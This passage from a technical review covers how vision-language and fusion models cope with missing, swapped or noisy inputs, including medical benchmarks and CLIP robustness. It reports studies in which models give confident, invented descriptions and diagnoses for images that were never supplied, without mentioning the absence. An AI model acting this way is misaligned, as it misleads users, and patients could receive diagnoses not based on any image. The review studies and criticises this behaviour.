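| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

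Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's score by only one point on JAMA but by nearly 30 points on NEJM. A blur test on the JAMA questions would therefore probably have made the model look almost immune to blur. The questions themselves partly explain the difference between the two collections, since clinicians who rated both judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text.

Without the image, four of the five models did much better than chance on the 175 questions. GPT-4o got 3.4% because it usually declined to answer. Ordinary scoring counts declining as failure, although it is sensible when the only evidence is missing.

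A further test suggests that the other models found their clues in the original combination of options. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, exactly what random guessing would give. With images it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new options were easy to rule out. The right answer may tend to stand out among the wrong ones that a question writer chooses, or GPT-5 may have seen the published questions in training. Shuffling the options also lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images by 5.7 points, but that is a difference of only ten questions and may be due to chance.

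For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The new images did affect its answers, since a model that ignored them would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues take such drops as evidence that models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers. Some of the loss may come from question text that still fits the old image, or from harder replacement images, a possibility that they acknowledge. With only 40 questions, the second score also has a standard error of about 8 points.

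### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

Many models answer questions about an image even when it is missing. *Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), defines a "mirage" as a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as what number a licence plate shows, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, more than 60% of the time, the models answered without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt, as judged by GPT-5. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

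The invented details could be very specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number "BYR 3342". Asked about the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for diagnoses from missing scans and photographs, 200 times for each of five image types, and its answers skewed towards serious disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. They had told the model that one image was attached, so it had some reason to answer as if there were one. But an app can send the same kind of prompt when an upload fails, and the user may then receive a diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

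The same study ran four models on six benchmarks without images and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. It also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a collection of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out test questions from ReXVQA, this model beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is uneven because the small model had learned patterns in this benchmark's questions and answers, and the others presumably had no such training. The result shows that a model can do well on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray, but it doesn't show that the larger models answered without using the images.

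The wording of the prompt also affects scores when the image is missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. In MMMU-Pro, asking for a guess gave a lower score in 23 subjects and a higher one in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, a cautious one for open guessing and another that exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark while behaving as if an image were there. However, the prompt that asked for a guess also told the model to write down its reasons, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

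In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) divide mirages differently. They suggest that some come from clues in the text and others from a false image that the model forms internally. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of two open models, recorded while an image was present. The probes had to distinguish two groups of answers. One group closely matched what the model wrote without the image, and the other answered questions for which its response had stated that the image was needed. On VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions with few textual clues, linear probes were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for a classifier that used only the words of the response. The probes were generally less accurate on benchmarks with richer text, which would make sense if both kinds of mirage occur there.

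Probes that compared activations with and without the image reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD. The labels depended on what the model wrote without the image, and the probes' inputs included its activations from that same run, so the scores are less impressive than they look. The evidence is correlational, and Ben-Levi and colleagues call the division into two mechanisms a hypothesis.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the text?

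The figure of 70% to 80% is an average of ratios, each dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. This ratio overstates what the text contributes, because it counts lucky guesses as accuracy kept. If c is the accuracy of random guessing, a fairer measure subtracts it from both scores:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images} - c}{\text{accuracy with images} - c}$$

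For GPT-5 on the 175 questions, the ratio is 37.7/66.3, or 57%, before the correction and 17.7/46.3, or 38%, after it. The table applies the same correction to other results, all from questions with five options. MicroVQA is a benchmark of questions about microscope images.

| Model and questions | With images | Without images | Plain ratio | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 175 NEJM questions | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |
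| GPT-5, all NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The problem is worst for yes-or-no questions, such as the VQA-RAD questions that Asadi and colleagues used. A model that got 70% right with images and guessed at random without them, getting about 50% right, would have a ratio of 71%, even though it had learned nothing from the text.

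Asadi and colleagues also state that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA. It answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images, and adding images raised its accuracy by 36.7 points.

Even the corrected share measures only what a model can do without the image, not how it answered when it had one. Answering from the text also isn't necessarily a fault. A doctor who reads about a fever and a productive cough will suspect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray, and a model that ignored such information would diagnose less accurately. The correction for chance makes little difference to GPT-5's result on the full NEJM set because the case descriptions are informative. A high score without images may therefore reflect the benchmark more than the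 model.

Asadi and colleagues accept that models use images, but they object to treating scores on these benchmarks as measures of visual understanding. They also argue that a reliable model should ask for the missing image. That seems to me the right standard for use in medicine, whatever one thinks of the benchmarks, because prior knowledge can justify suspecting pneumonia but not describing an X-ray that does not exist.

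### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It runs every model in a comparison on the benchmark without images, deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions and 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA and from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro.

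B-Clean also deletes many sound questions, because models can guess the right answer without the image. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would then delete about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. Real models often make the same guess, so the share deleted because of lucky guesses is probably smaller, but it grows with every model added to the comparison.

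The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because in many of them the most plausible answer from the text is wrong. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute and recommend using them only to compare the tested models. Even those comparisons are uncertain. The ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but each time GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places and finished within 2 points of each other, which is within the sampling error.

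### Replacing the X-ray with a cat

Replacing the image is more informative than removing it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, 1,852 of which ask whether a particular finding is present. The systems were five multimodal models, two language models that received only the question, and a classifier that received only the image.

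In one test, researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three multimodal models, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, then answered "No" to every question about a finding that they did not decline. Gemma declined to answer 1,599 times when given the cat photograph, nearly always on the grounds that the picture showed no chest.

Without a proper image, a model's accuracy depends on its default answer and on the mix of correct answers in the test. A model that always answers "No" would score 54% on the 1,400 questions, 750 of which ask about an absent finding, and 0% on the 452 questions where every finding is present. The language model MedGemma-27B-text, which received no image, scored 91.8% on those 452 questions because it nearly always answered "Yes", but only 46.4% on the other 1,400.

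Lotfinia and colleagues therefore base their main test on real X-rays from other patients. One replacement has the same correct answer as the original and the other has the opposite answer. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would keep all its answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second. The difference between the two rates of change measures how far the answers follow the relevant content of the image:

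$$\text{premium} = \text{\% changed (opposite answer)} - \text{\% changed (same answer)}$$

Gemma changed about 54% of its correct answers when the right answer was reversed and 22% when it was not, a difference of about 31 points. The difference was about 30 points for MedGemma-1.5-4B and 23 for Qwen. These models use the image, but imperfectly. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6% respectively, so its answers responded to the image without following the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered "Yes" to every question whatever the image showed, so corrupting the images would not have lowered its score.

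The researchers also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. The three models that use the image then changed 18% to 34% of their correct answers, more than when a black rectangle of the same size was placed elsewhere. A low rate doesn't prove that a model looks in the wrong place, because two radiologists who saw the same altered images kept most of their correct answers, changing 38% and 13%. Some evidence apparently remained outside the marked area. The radiologists were more accurate overall, scoring 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, compared with 50% to 73% for the eight systems.

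### Irrelevant objects and text

A clear image can also mislead a model if it contains something irrelevant to the question. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, built Distract-Bench to test this. They used an image generator to add true but irrelevant content to charts, diagrams, photographs and other images. People then checked that the correct answers had not changed, which left 506 questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1% and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%.

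The added content seems to have caused many of these errors. It came up in 53% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 9% of its correct ones. A mention doesn't prove that the added content caused the error, but such a large difference would be surprising if the models were failing only because the questions were hard.

Irrelevant text outside the image often lowers accuracy more than an irrelevant image does. *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) added each separately to school science questions. An unrelated hint lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 7.0 points and that of GPT-4o by 2.0. An unrelated image, added to questions that had none, lowered their accuracy by 2.3 and 0.5 points respectively. Placing a second, irrelevant image beside the original one raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 6.6 points. Since the second image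 was irrelevant to the question, the change in format probably affected how the model answered.

### Misspelled questions and contradictory text

Typing errors in the question can lower accuracy as much as a poor image. In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, swapped and replaced letters in medical questions. In a separate test, they added the streaks that appear in a CT scan made from too few angles. The table shows accuracy on questions with a fixed set of answers.

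| Model | Original | Misspelled question | Streaked CT image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 66.8% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 66.8% | 60.7% |
| InternVL-3-9B | 75.7% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Misspellings lowered InternVL's score by 16.4 points, more than the streaks did. GPT-5-mini's score fell by only 2.5 points. The percentages suggest that the test had 280 questions, in which case that drop is seven questions. A spelling checker might prevent some of this harm with little effort, but it could also replace an unusual medical term with the wrong word.

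There is less evidence on text that contradicts the picture. Liu and colleagues include contradictory hints, but their example, a claim that the Earth is flat, contradicts general knowledge rather than the image. The remaining 696 questions in the chest X-ray study test this more directly by asking whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. In 576 of them, the sentence contains a deliberate error. Gemma and Qwen scored about 29 points higher than MedGemma-27B-text, which received no image. But because most of the sentences were wrong, a model could raise its score by answering "No" more often.

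Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and false sentences, removes this advantage. By that measure, Gemma and Qwen were less than one point better than the model without images, and Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference. Both models used the X-ray when asked about a finding, but they showed no clear ability to use it to catch false sentences, so a hospital could not rely on either to check reports.

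### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning models, such as the "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, were no better at ignoring distractors in Distract-Bench, although they often do better on difficult problems. Sun and colleagues compared six of them with the models they were developed from or with a version that answers without long reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points when distractors were added, and its five reasoning variants lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points, and its "Thinking" version lost 4.0.

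Ordinary corruptions of the same 506 images produced no such disadvantage, so the extra loss seems specific to distracting content. This is probably because a longer chain of steps gives a model more chances to take up an irrelevant detail and build on it. All six comparisons differ in the same direction, but five share one baseline, and the difference for Qwen3-VL is small for a test of this size. The result also doesn't clearly extend to distracting text. In the science questions, an unrelated hint lowered the scores of two reasoning models by 5.8 and 6.7 points, slightly less than the 7.0 points that Qwen2.5-VL lost.

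Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not help much with medical images either. Gu and colleagues tried this on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points, though differences of a few points mean little with so few questions. In the explanations, they found correct answers accompanied by invented visual findings, and early misreadings of an image that later steps reinforced. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions models wrote with and without an image. A user therefore cannot tell from a detailed explanation whether the model used the image.

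## Why can a model trained on several inputs do worse than one trained on a single input?

Some multimodal language models lose little accuracy when the image is missing, because they answer from the text. Many fusion models instead depend so heavily on one input that, when it is noisy or missing, they do worse than a model that never used it. In principle, a model with two inputs could avoid this by ignoring that input. But it usually learns how to weight its inputs from clean, complete data, and those weights can be wrong for the data it is later used on.

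### Weighting two estimates

Suppose two instruments measure the same distance. Their errors are independent and average out to zero, but the first has an error variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4. With weights w and 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

$$\text{variance} = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$$

Weighting the two instruments equally gives a variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than the first instrument's variance of 1. The combined variance is smallest when each weight is proportional to the inverse of that instrument's variance. Here those weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance falls to 0.8, which is better than either instrument alone.

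If fog raises the second variance to 16, the old weights give a combined variance of 1.28, so the first instrument alone would again be better. The correct weights are now about 0.94 and 0.06, which give a variance of 0.94. Even a very noisy second input helps a little if the weights account for the noise.

A missing input can do more harm than a noisy one. Many models replace it with zeros, and a zero is a wrong measurement of the distance. If two inputs have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the second is missing, the combined estimate would be 20% too short on average.

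### Early evidence from missing text

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, showed that this happens in real models. They used ViLT, a network that processes image patches and words together from its first layer. They trained it on complete image-text pairs, then removed 70% of the texts from the test data. For comparison, they trained the same network on images alone.

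The three tasks use different scores. For predicting film genres from a poster and a plot summary, the score is F1, which combines the share of predicted genres that are right with the share of true genres that the model finds. For recognising dishes, it is accuracy. For detecting hateful memes, it is the percentage chance that the model ranks a hateful meme above a harmless one, so random guessing scores 50.

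| Task | Both inputs, all text present | Both inputs, 30% of text present | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres (MM-IMDb) | 55.3 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Dishes (Food-101) | 91.9 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 70.2 | 60.2 | 56.3 |

The averages understate the problem because they include the dishes that kept their text. If the model classified its usual 91.9% of those dishes correctly, it must have classified only about 55% of the others correctly, since 0.3 × 91.9 + 0.7 × 54.8 ≈ 65.9. The result with 10% of the text, 58.4%, implies almost the same figure. The model trained on both inputs was therefore about 17 points less accurate on photographs without text than the model trained on photographs alone.

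The film result is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, the model trained on both inputs scores 35.0 on posters alone, the same as the image-only model. That is hard to reconcile with its score of 31.2 when some plot summaries are also present, because extra information should not lower the score.

Ma and colleagues also compared early fusion, which merges the inputs at the first layer, with late fusion, which merges them at the last. With 30% of the text, early fusion was better on Hateful Memes (60.2 against 57.8), late fusion was better on Food-101 (69.1 against 65.9), and the two were nearly equal on MM-IMDb. The words and picture of a hateful meme may each be harmless on their own, so a model has to relate them, whereas a recipe's text usually identifies the dish by itself.

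### The same pattern in 27 comparisons

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained nine kinds of model on three datasets. These included simple fusion networks, CLIP-type encoders and BLIP-2, a vision-language model, with an added classifier. They tested each model with both image and text and with the image removed, and compared it with a model of the same design trained on text alone.

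In all 27 comparisons, the model trained on both images and text scored lowest when tested without the image. When tested with both inputs, it scored highest in 26 comparisons and tied with the model trained only on text in the other. The table shows F1 scores for four of the comparisons. SNLI-VE tests whether a model can tell if a picture supports or contradicts a sentence, and IU-XRay contains chest X-rays with reports. Cross-attention uses each input's features to select information from the other's.

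| Dataset and model | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on text | Trained on both, tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 |
| SNLI-VE, BLIP-2 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| IU-XRay, concatenated features | 86.4 | 81.9 | 80.7 |
| Hateful Memes, gated fusion | 68.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

Removing the image lowered scores by an average of 4.7 points, with a range from 0.1 to 20.3. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the image contains information. That part is roughly 1.4 points, the average gap between models trained only on text and models with full input. The models that had lost their image scored another 3.3 points below the text-only models, so most of the loss came from how they had learned to use the text, not from the missing information. This additional loss varied by dataset, from about 7 points on SNLI-VE to 1.5 on each of the other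 two.

Sui and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' weights. The singular value decomposition of a layer's weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ, ranks the directions in its input by how strongly the layer responds to them. The columns of V are these directions. Taking the top k from the model trained on both inputs (TI) and from the text-only model (T), they measured the angles between the two sets:

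$$\theta_i = \arccos\,\sigma_i\!\left(V_{\text{TI},k}^{\top}V_{\text{T},k}\right)$$

Here σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. If the angles are zero, both layers respond most strongly to the same features. The average angle correlated closely with the loss from removing the image (r = 0.91, after adjusting for differences in scale between model families).

This doesn't establish that the rotation causes the loss. SNLI-VE has about 353,000 training examples, Hateful Memes 8,500 and IU-XRay under 3,000. With more examples, the weights can move further and the model can learn more from the images, so dataset size could increase both quantities independently. The 27 points also share datasets and encoders, so they are weaker evidence than 27 separate experiments.

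Changing the weights is a better test. Sui and colleagues selected one layer in each model and rotated its top eight directions three-quarters of the way towards those of the text-only model. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, this raised the score when the image was missing from 66.4 to 74.4 and barely changed the score with full input. In BLIP-2, the gain was only 0.01 points.

One control experiment casts doubt on this explanation. A slightly different formula for the same rotation raised the score only to 66.8, which is 7.6 points lower than with the first formula. Yet at 16°, the average angle in that layer, one formula turns the direction by 12.00° and the other by 12.02°. Even at a right angle, they differ by only about 4°. If the size of the rotation is what matters, such similar edits should not produce such different scores.

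The edit requires a text-only model as its target, and that model already scores 81.9 without the image. A developer could more simply keep both models and use the text-only one whenever the image is missing. This takes more storage, and the number of models grows quickly, since three inputs have seven possible combinations.

### How one input comes to dominate

Joint training can also leave one part of a model poorly trained. Consider a model that decides between two emotions from a voice and a face. Each branch produces a score for the correct emotion, and the model adds the two:

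$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{voice}}+z_{\text{face}})}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{face}}} = -(1-p)$$

The last expression is the training signal for both the face and voice branches. At the start both scores are zero, so p is 0.5 and the signal has size 0.5. Suppose the voice branch learns quickly and reaches a score of 3 while the face branch has learned nothing. Then p rises to 0.95 and the signal falls to about 0.05 for both branches. The face branch now receives about a tenth of the signal it would receive if it were trained alone.

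Results on CREMA-D, a collection of short clips in which actors speak with one of six emotions, fit this account. In *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens*, Reza, Patil and colleagues (2025) report that a fusion method called FiLM recognised 60.1% of the emotions from sound and video and 53.9% from sound alone, but only 18.7% from video alone, close to the 17% expected from guessing. The video does contain useful information, since a network that Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained on video alone for *Multimodal Negative Learning* reached 56.2%. The gap between the two video scores is very large, even though the studies differ in their set-ups and FiLM's low score may partly reflect fusion layers that were never trained with an input missing.

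Gradient balancing is meant to keep the branches learning at a similar pace. During training, OGM-GE (2022) compares the branches' confidence in the correct answers and shrinks the updates to the encoder that is ahead. It also adds random noise to the updates to help the model generalise. In the same list of CREMA-D results, OGM-GE scored 28.1% on video alone and 68.1% on both inputs. MLA, a later method that trains the modalities in turn, scored 64.9% and 79.7%.

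Balancing does not always work. Sui and colleagues adapted OGM-GE to three of their models on three datasets, and in all nine cases it lowered the score both with and without the image. On IU-XRay, for example, the score of a model that concatenates its features fell from 80.7 to 72.6 without the image and from 86.4 to 77.5 with it. Most of these models differ in architecture from those OGM-GE was designed for, so the adaptation may partly explain the lower scores.

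Gong and colleagues point out a different risk. Some methods train the weaker branch to imitate the stronger one, and it can then lose answers that it used to get right and the stronger branch got wrong. Their alternative lets the stronger branch teach only how to divide probability among the wrong answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\sum_{k\neq y} p_k^{\text{strong}}\log p_k^{\text{weak}}$$

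Both branches still learn the right answer from the label y. For each example, the method picks as "strong" the branch that gives the right answer a higher probability and a wider lead over the most probable wrong answer. On CREMA-D, the method raised the accuracy of equal-weight fusion from 68.0% to 73.7%.

### Training with inputs removed

The most direct remedy is to remove inputs during training as well. In modality dropout, each training step randomly leaves out one of the inputs, so the model has to learn to answer from what remains. A related approach trains on the complete and incomplete versions of the same example together:

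$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{both}}$$

Ma and colleagues combined this loss with an automatic search for the best layer at which to merge the inputs. With only 10% of the text present, accuracy on Food-101 rose from 58.4% to 73.3%, and the F1 score on MM-IMDb rose from 23.1 to 37.3. Both results are slightly better than those of the image-only models.

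Sui and colleagues found much the same in 2026. Retraining the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE with and without images raised its score without the image from 66.4 to 79.9, much more than their own edit did, and lowered its score with full input by 0.9 points. For BLIP-2, where the edit had failed, retraining added 4.4 points. Retraining was only moderately slower than the edit once the time for training the text-only model is counted. It looks like the better choice for anyone who can still retrain a model.

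Randomly dropping inputs during training does not guarantee that a model will cope with missing inputs. In *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026*, Truong and Clark (2026) trained a brain tumour classifier on MRI scans, microscope slides of tumour tissue and radiology reports, apparently dropping each available input with a probability of one half. On 36 test patients, its average F1 score was 0.80 with all three inputs, 0.72 without the reports and 0.64 without the slides. On 18 other patients who had never had slides taken, it scored 0.49 with or without their reports.

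Only 29% of the training patients had slides, yet the system came to depend on them. Truong and Clark suggest that it learned patterns that don't carry over to patients without slides. The organisers' simpler baseline did better when slides were missing, scoring 0.74 on the first group and 0.80 on the second. The comparison is uncertain because the test groups are small. The baseline also supposedly ignored the reports but did much worse without them, so its description seems to be wrong.

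### Substituting the missing input

A model can replace a missing input with an estimate instead of zeros. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes using the average value of that input as one of the simplest methods, and notes that such naive filling can give poor results. The average is the same for every example, regardless of what the remaining input contains.

Reza and colleagues make the estimate depend on the input that is present. In a transformer encoder, a special vector called the class token gathers information from the whole input and serves as its summary. They add a second vector to each encoder, the proxy token, and train it to match the class token of the other encoder. The image encoder thus produces a summary of the image and a guess at the summary of the text. Training minimises the error on the task plus a penalty for wrong guesses:

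$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.2\left(\lVert \hat{c}_{\text{text}} - c_{\text{text}}\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{c}_{\text{image}} - c_{\text{image}}\rVert^2\right)$$

Here c is a class token and ĉ is its proxy, and the penalty is averaged over the training pairs in which both inputs are present. At inference, the model adds the class tokens of the image and the text and classifies the sum. If the text is missing, the model uses the proxy in place of the text's class token. The pretrained encoders stay fixed apart from small added matrices, so training changes only 0.27 million of about 196 million parameters.

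The method reached 94.5% on Food-101 with both inputs, 85.3% without the images and 75.7% without the text. Much of its benefit comes from modality dropout during training. On MM-IMDb with every poster missing, the full method scored 32.1 points more than a model trained without dropout or proxies, but only 11.6 points more than one trained with dropout. Removing the penalty for wrong guesses lowered the score on Food-101 by 2.5 points without text and by 1.0 without images. Some comparisons with other methods are uneven. On CREMA-D, the method far outperformed OGM-GE and MLA, but its model had 172 million parameters and theirs had about 22 million.

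A proxy cannot recover information that the remaining input lacks. A prediction that minimises squared error tends towards the average of the possible answers, so the proxy for a missing plot summary represents the typical summary for that kind of poster. For short films and documentaries, using proxies for missing text slightly lowered scores. Reza and colleagues think the posters alone do not contain enough information to identify these genres.

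### Weights that follow the quality of the input

If an input is noisy but present, the instrument example suggests reducing its weight. Quality-aware fusion, also called dynamic fusion, estimates from each example how reliable each branch is and sets the weights accordingly. There is a mathematical argument for doing this. Write $\ell_m$ for the loss of branch m on its own and $w_m$ for its weight, where the weights add up to one. If the model averages the branches' probabilities and uses the usual logarithmic loss, then the expected loss of the combination satisfies

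$$E[\ell_{\text{fused}}] \;\le\; \sum_m E[w_m\ell_m] \;=\; \sum_m \Big(E[w_m]\,E[\ell_m] + \text{Cov}(w_m,\ell_m)\Big)$$

With fixed weights, the covariance is zero. If each branch gets more weight on the examples where its loss is low, the covariance is negative and the bound falls.

Suppose the image branch has a loss of 0.2 on clear pictures and 1.4 on foggy ones, half of the pictures are foggy, and the text branch always has a loss of 0.6. Equal weights give a bound of 0.70. Giving the image branch a weight of 0.9 when the picture is clear and 0.1 when it is foggy lowers the bound to 0.46. Swapping these two weights raises it to 0.94.

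The guarantee therefore assumes that the weights go down when the loss goes up. A model in use cannot measure its loss, so it must use a substitute such as the branch's own confidence, which fails when a branch is confident but wrong. The result is also only an upper bound, so reducing the bound does not ensure higher accuracy.

Evidential fusion estimates reliability differently. Each branch reports an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of K classes, which the method converts into beliefs $b_k$ and an uncertainty u that together add up to one:

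$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{K+\sum_j e_j}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{K+\sum_j e_j}$$

If there are two classes and a branch has 8 units of evidence for "stop" and none for "give way", its belief in "stop" is 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.2. A second branch with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, so the rule for combining branches leaves the first branch's beliefs unchanged, which is the desired behaviour in fog.

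The rule behaves badly when confident branches disagree. The combined uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{u_1u_2}{1-C}$$

where C, the conflict, adds up the products of the branches' beliefs in different classes. If the second branch has 8 units of evidence for "give way", C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the combined uncertainty is 0.04/0.36 ≈ 0.11. The two signs come out equally likely, yet the method reports less uncertainty than either branch did alone.

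Gong and colleagues added noise to half of the inputs and tested both kinds of method, including QMF, a quality-aware method from 2023, and TMC, an evidential one. The MVSA dataset contains social media posts whose text and picture express a positive, negative or neutral sentiment. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three noise levels, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MVSA: 0 | 5 | 10 | CREMA-D: 0 | 5 | 10 |
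|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better single input | 75.6 | 69.5 | 47.4 | 60.7 | 59.6 | 49.5 |
| Equal weights | 76.9 | 63.5 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 64.3 | 52.4 |
| TMC | 74.9 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| QMF | 78.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 50.8 |

On MVSA at noise level 5, weighting the inputs equally scored 6 points lower than using text alone, just as averaging readings from a good instrument and a bad one can be less accurate than using the good one. QMF scored 4 points higher than text alone. At level 10, the noise had also badly damaged the text, and all three ways of combining the inputs did better than text alone.

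The CREMA-D test, which combined sound and video, gave a different result. Equal weights beat the better single input at every noise level. QMF was no better than equal weights, while TMC was less accurate on clean clips but almost 6 points more accurate at the highest noise level. The noise in this test affected both inputs. Background noise in a real place affects the voice but not the picture, which is why some speech recognition systems read lip movements.

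So neither method is a safe default. On NYU Depth V2, which pairs colour photographs of rooms with depth images, QMF was slightly worse than equal weights at every noise level, and TMC was 10 points worse at the highest. The two inputs are about equally informative, with 63.3% and 62.7% accuracy on clean data, so equal weights are already close to the best choice and errors in estimating reliability can only do harm. On MVSA at noise level 5, text was 20 points more accurate than images, so there was much more to gain from adjusting the weights.

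## Why did CLIP withstand changes of dataset better than earlier image classifiers?

Models can also fail on clear images that differ from their training images. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure, although people do about equally well on both. CLIP loses only about 6, as Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Radford and colleagues (2021) tested zero-shot CLIP on seven test sets with natural changes, including ImageNetV2, and reported that it reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%.

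Four of the other test sets recur in work on this result. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, misclassified.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, including its captions, its loss and its 400 million web images, so its robustness alone did not show which of them was responsible. Later experiments indicate that most of the improvement came from the choice of training images. Much of CLIP's advantage on sketches and paintings comes from having trained on such images.

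### Separating robustness from accuracy

Effective robustness is meant to discount the head start of a model that is simply more accurate in general. To calculate it, researchers take many ordinary ImageNet models and plot their accuracy on the shifted set against their accuracy on the original one. The points lie close to a straight line if both accuracies are on the logit scale, where logit(a) = log(a/(1 − a)). The line, with intercept c and slope m, gives a predicted accuracy β, and effective robustness ρ is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

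$$\text{logit}\,\beta(a_{\text{original}}) = c + m\,\text{logit}(a_{\text{original}}), \qquad \rho = a_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(a_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose the line has an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 1. A model with 76% accuracy on the original set has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.35, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 58.7% on the shifted set. If the model scores 70% there, its effective robustness is 11.3 percentage points.

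The measure can mislead when models differ a lot in accuracy. Suppose an ordinary model on this line, with 76% accuracy on the original set and 58.7% on the shifted one, answers half of the questions at random from 1,000 classes. Its scores fall to about 38% and 29.4%. The line predicts only 21.6% for a model with 38% on the original set, so random guessing appears to add 7.8 points of effective robustness. Comparisons are safest between models with similar accuracy on the original set.

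### Testing the candidate causes

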